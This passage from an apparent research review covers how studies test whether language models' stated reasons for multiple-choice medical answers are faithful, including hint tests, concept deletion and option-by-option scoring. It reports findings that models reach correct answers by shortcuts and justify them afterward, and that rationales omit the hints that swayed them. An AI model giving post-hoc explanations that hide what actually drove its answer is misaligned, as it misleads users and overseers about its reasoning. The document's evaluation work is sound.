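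Asking for reasons also changed some of the answers. On the same questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77% when it gave only a number to 62% when it explained every option, and the other models' accuracy fell by four or five points.

The prompt required a reason for every option, so this study measures whether refutations are sound. It doesn't show whether a model asked only to explain its answer would mention the other options.

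### Faithfulness tests that use multiple-choice questions

Researchers who run hint tests on exam sets such as MMLU and GPQA choose multiple-choice questions largely for convenience, because a hint can point to a specific wrong option and a changed answer is easy to count. They check whether the rationale mentions the hint, not how it evaluates the options. A rationale that consists only of "A professor favors (d)" can pass, even though it gives no argument against the other options.

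In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested faithfulness differently, using 150 medical exam questions. Six models answered each question and listed the clinical concepts behind their choice. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), and Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward.

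At least part of this has a simpler explanation. If several findings point to the same diagnosis, removing one shouldn't change the answer, even if the model used them all. Models also tend to give inconsistent answers to questions they get wrong, so any edit is more likely to change those answers. The data fit this explanation, because deletions changed an answer less often when the model had given it more consistently across ten runs. Deleting details the model hadn't cited would show how much of the effect comes from this inconsistency. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causes are diagnoses that don't appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

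### What recent evaluations score

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the reasoning itself. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors checked 75 samples of a model's reasoning, each about one answer option, for problems including medical mistakes and overlooked information. They traced most problems to gaps in the model's medical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues scored rationales against doctors' lists of steps, and also report a case in which flawed reasoning led to the correct answer. FaithCoT-Bench's experts looked for neglected options, but as a sign of unfaithfulness. PINTO's raters scored completeness without scoring refutations separately.

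| Study | What it scores | Checks reasons against each wrong option | Tests what influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | coverage of doctors' steps | only if they are on the list | no |
| *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* | errors and overlooked information | reviews samples about single options | no |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | soundness of the reason for each option | yes, where a doctor's commentary exists | no |
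| Bolla and colleagues | effect of deleting cited concepts | no | yes |

None of these studies measures how often a model addresses every rejected option when asked only to explain its answer. An evaluator could start by counting the rejected options each rationale addresses. Raters should agree more easily on this count than on whether a rationale contains "enough" information. Someone who knows the subject would still have to judge whether each reason is sound.

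None of these evaluations tests whether the model's stated reasons for rejecting options influenced its choice. Researchers could test this by editing an option so that the model's objection no longer applies. For example, if a model says it rejected (c) because sunlight is free, they could replace "expensive" in that option with "free of charge". A model that relied on the objection should now give (c) more probability. If the probability doesn't change, the objection probably had little influence on the original choice, even if it was sound.
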